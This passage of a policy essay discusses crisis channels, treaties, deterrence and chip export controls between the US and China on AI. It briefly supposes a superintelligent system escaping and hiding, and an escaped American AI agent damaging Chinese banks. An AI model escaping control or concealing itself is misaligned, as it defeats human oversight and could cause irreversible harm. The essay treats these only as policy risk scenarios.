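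The statistical evidence is much less clear. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states over more than a century and found support for the paradox. When both states had nuclear weapons, war was far less likely but smaller clashes were more common. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller noted that the earlier work implied that two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, an absurdly large effect based on very few cases. Using better methods, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in either wars or smaller clashes.

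An AI channel should encourage risk-taking less than nuclear weapons do, since few leaders would take a large risk just because they could telephone afterwards. The Chinese strategists who compare hotlines to seat belts have a similar theory, that protection makes people take more risks. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this theory and found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths and did not noticeably make people drive more dangerously.

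The objection is still worth taking seriously because its break-even point is easy to calculate. If rivals have four AI crises a decade and each has a 2% chance of ending in war, they should expect 0.08 wars. A channel that halved the chance to 1% would do more harm than good only if it led to more than eight crises a decade. A division of labour might increase this risk more than a phone line would, because a government that expected others to help clean up its accidents would bear less of their cost. The developer's home country should therefore pay a large share of the cleanup bill.

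### Treating incidents and leaving the race alone

A stronger criticism is that crisis management deals with the results of the race and not its causes. Suppose the race doubles the number of dangerous incidents every year, and good crisis management cuts the chance that each one becomes a catastrophe by 80%. The total danger would return to its starting level in a little over two years.

The Cold War partly supports this criticism. The world had roughly twice as many nuclear warheads in 1986 as in 1963, when the hotline opened. Crisis management did not slow that build-up, and the large cuts came only with later treaties and the end of the Cold War. But those treaties could help only because the superpowers had survived until then.

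The parallel with nuclear crises fails if an AI system could cause irreversible harm before anybody noticed. Nuclear crises left leaders some time to back down. If a superintelligent system escaped and hid, they might have no time, and a well-staffed duty desk would make no difference. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to stop before anyone trains such a system. The objection shows that crisis management is not a complete policy. It does not show that governments should wait for a treaty before they learn to warn each other, particularly since existing models can already cause incidents.

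### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues are pessimistic about the alternatives. Washington sees no reason to let an agreement constrain its companies, and Beijing will not accept outside inspection. They think binding rules may become possible only after a crisis has made the harm from doing nothing obvious. For a short time, leaders would pay attention and opponents would find it harder to block a deal.

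They compare three crises to see when this happens:

| Crisis | International result | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crash of 2007–08 | New banking rules and a stronger system of oversight | It hurt all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries could already act |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Very little, though Britain improved its own response | The malware hit 200,000 computers in a day, but no international body had the authority to act |
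| COVID-19 | No strong system for similar threats | Governments argued about its origin and blamed each other |

An AI crisis is therefore more likely to lead to lasting rules if the cause is clear, the harm falls on all the major powers and suitable institutions already exist. But many of the AI incidents that could start a conflict would look more like COVID-19. If an American agent damaged Chinese banks and nobody could agree why, the two governments would probably end up further apart.

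Most of Wilkinson and colleagues' advice is about preparing for a crisis, though they do not want one. They recommend that governments draft agreements now, settling the scope, main duties and wording in advance, and divide the text into parts so that they can use whichever ones fit the crisis. Their example is the Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. A draft existed for years before governments agreed on the amendment in 2016. For AI, the drafts could include red lines that activate emergency procedures. The paper also recommends setting up back-channels between officials and giving formal crisis duties to the government institutes that test AI.

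The Cuban missile crisis suggests that governments may negotiate even when good crisis management prevents a disaster, so such management need not work against this plan. The crisis ended without a war, yet within a year the superpowers had a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. A near miss can be enough if both sides are frightened and know how close they came, which is a good reason to share the facts afterwards. Governments also acted quickly after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. By September, they had adopted one convention on early notice of nuclear accidents and another on helping the countries affected.

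We cannot tell from three cases how often a crisis leads to good rules, and a severe crisis might lead to war instead. But drafting rules in advance takes little effort, and Scher and colleagues' treaty is already available as a starting point. Countries that don't prepare may also have little say in the rules. Wilkinson and colleagues note that many poorer countries suffered in the financial crash but had little influence on the rules that followed.

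### What can be combined

Crisis management and a treaty work well in sequence. The staged version of the draft treaty begins with openness and confidence-building, and inspectors would need a way to report suspicions quickly. The political danger is that American officials may resist warning channels if they come to see every one as a first step towards the global governance that Kratsios rejects.

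Deterrence needs a channel even more, since a government has to explain that it attacked one project and is not starting a war. But the powers would have to choose between frequent covert sabotage and useful warnings, because routine sabotage would ruin the channel's credibility. In the earlier example, Chinese officials thought there was a 30% chance that an escaped American agent was an attack, and a reassurance that was easy to give lowered this to 19%. If they knew that sabotage was American policy and started at 60%, the same reassurance would only lower their estimate to 45%. Engineers would also hesitate to tell a rival how their systems had failed if it might use the details in its next attack.

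An all-out bid for dominance conflicts with both a treaty and MAIM, but export controls are compatible with either. Hendrycks and colleagues support them to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, and the draft treaty would use them against countries that did not join. The November rule requires records of who is using chips abroad, and these could later help inspectors.

The harder question is whether Washington can restrict China's chips while asking for its help with AI incidents. In autumn 2026 it tried to do both. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, after the September summit, analysts saw the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Within a month, the United States had ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. On 21 October, China's Commerce Ministry condemned the order and, in the same statement, urged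 Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

The U.S. chip export rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia. China's Foreign Ministry called it economic coercion that went against what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026) and promised "necessary measures". Yet Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and two days after the protest they agreed to keep humans involved in military AI. Bessent said afterwards that competition would not affect that agreement.

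Pressure and talks can therefore coexist, at least for one autumn. Leaders managed this partly by avoiding the subject. Stan reports that American officials had said beforehand that Trump would not raise the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive and his ties to a Chinese businesswoman. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

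The talks may also have weakened the controls. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Washington loosened enforcement to preserve good relations, but the incident channel those relations were meant to produce had still not visibly opened.

Promises to keep the incident channel separate from trade disputes and chip enforcement would help, but both governments would find them hard to honour. Washington, for example, would be tempted to act if a warning revealed a hall full of smuggled chips. If the trade truce lapses in January and China responds to new tariffs or chip rules by walking out of the AI talks, that will show that the two policies are much harder to combine than they seemed in November.
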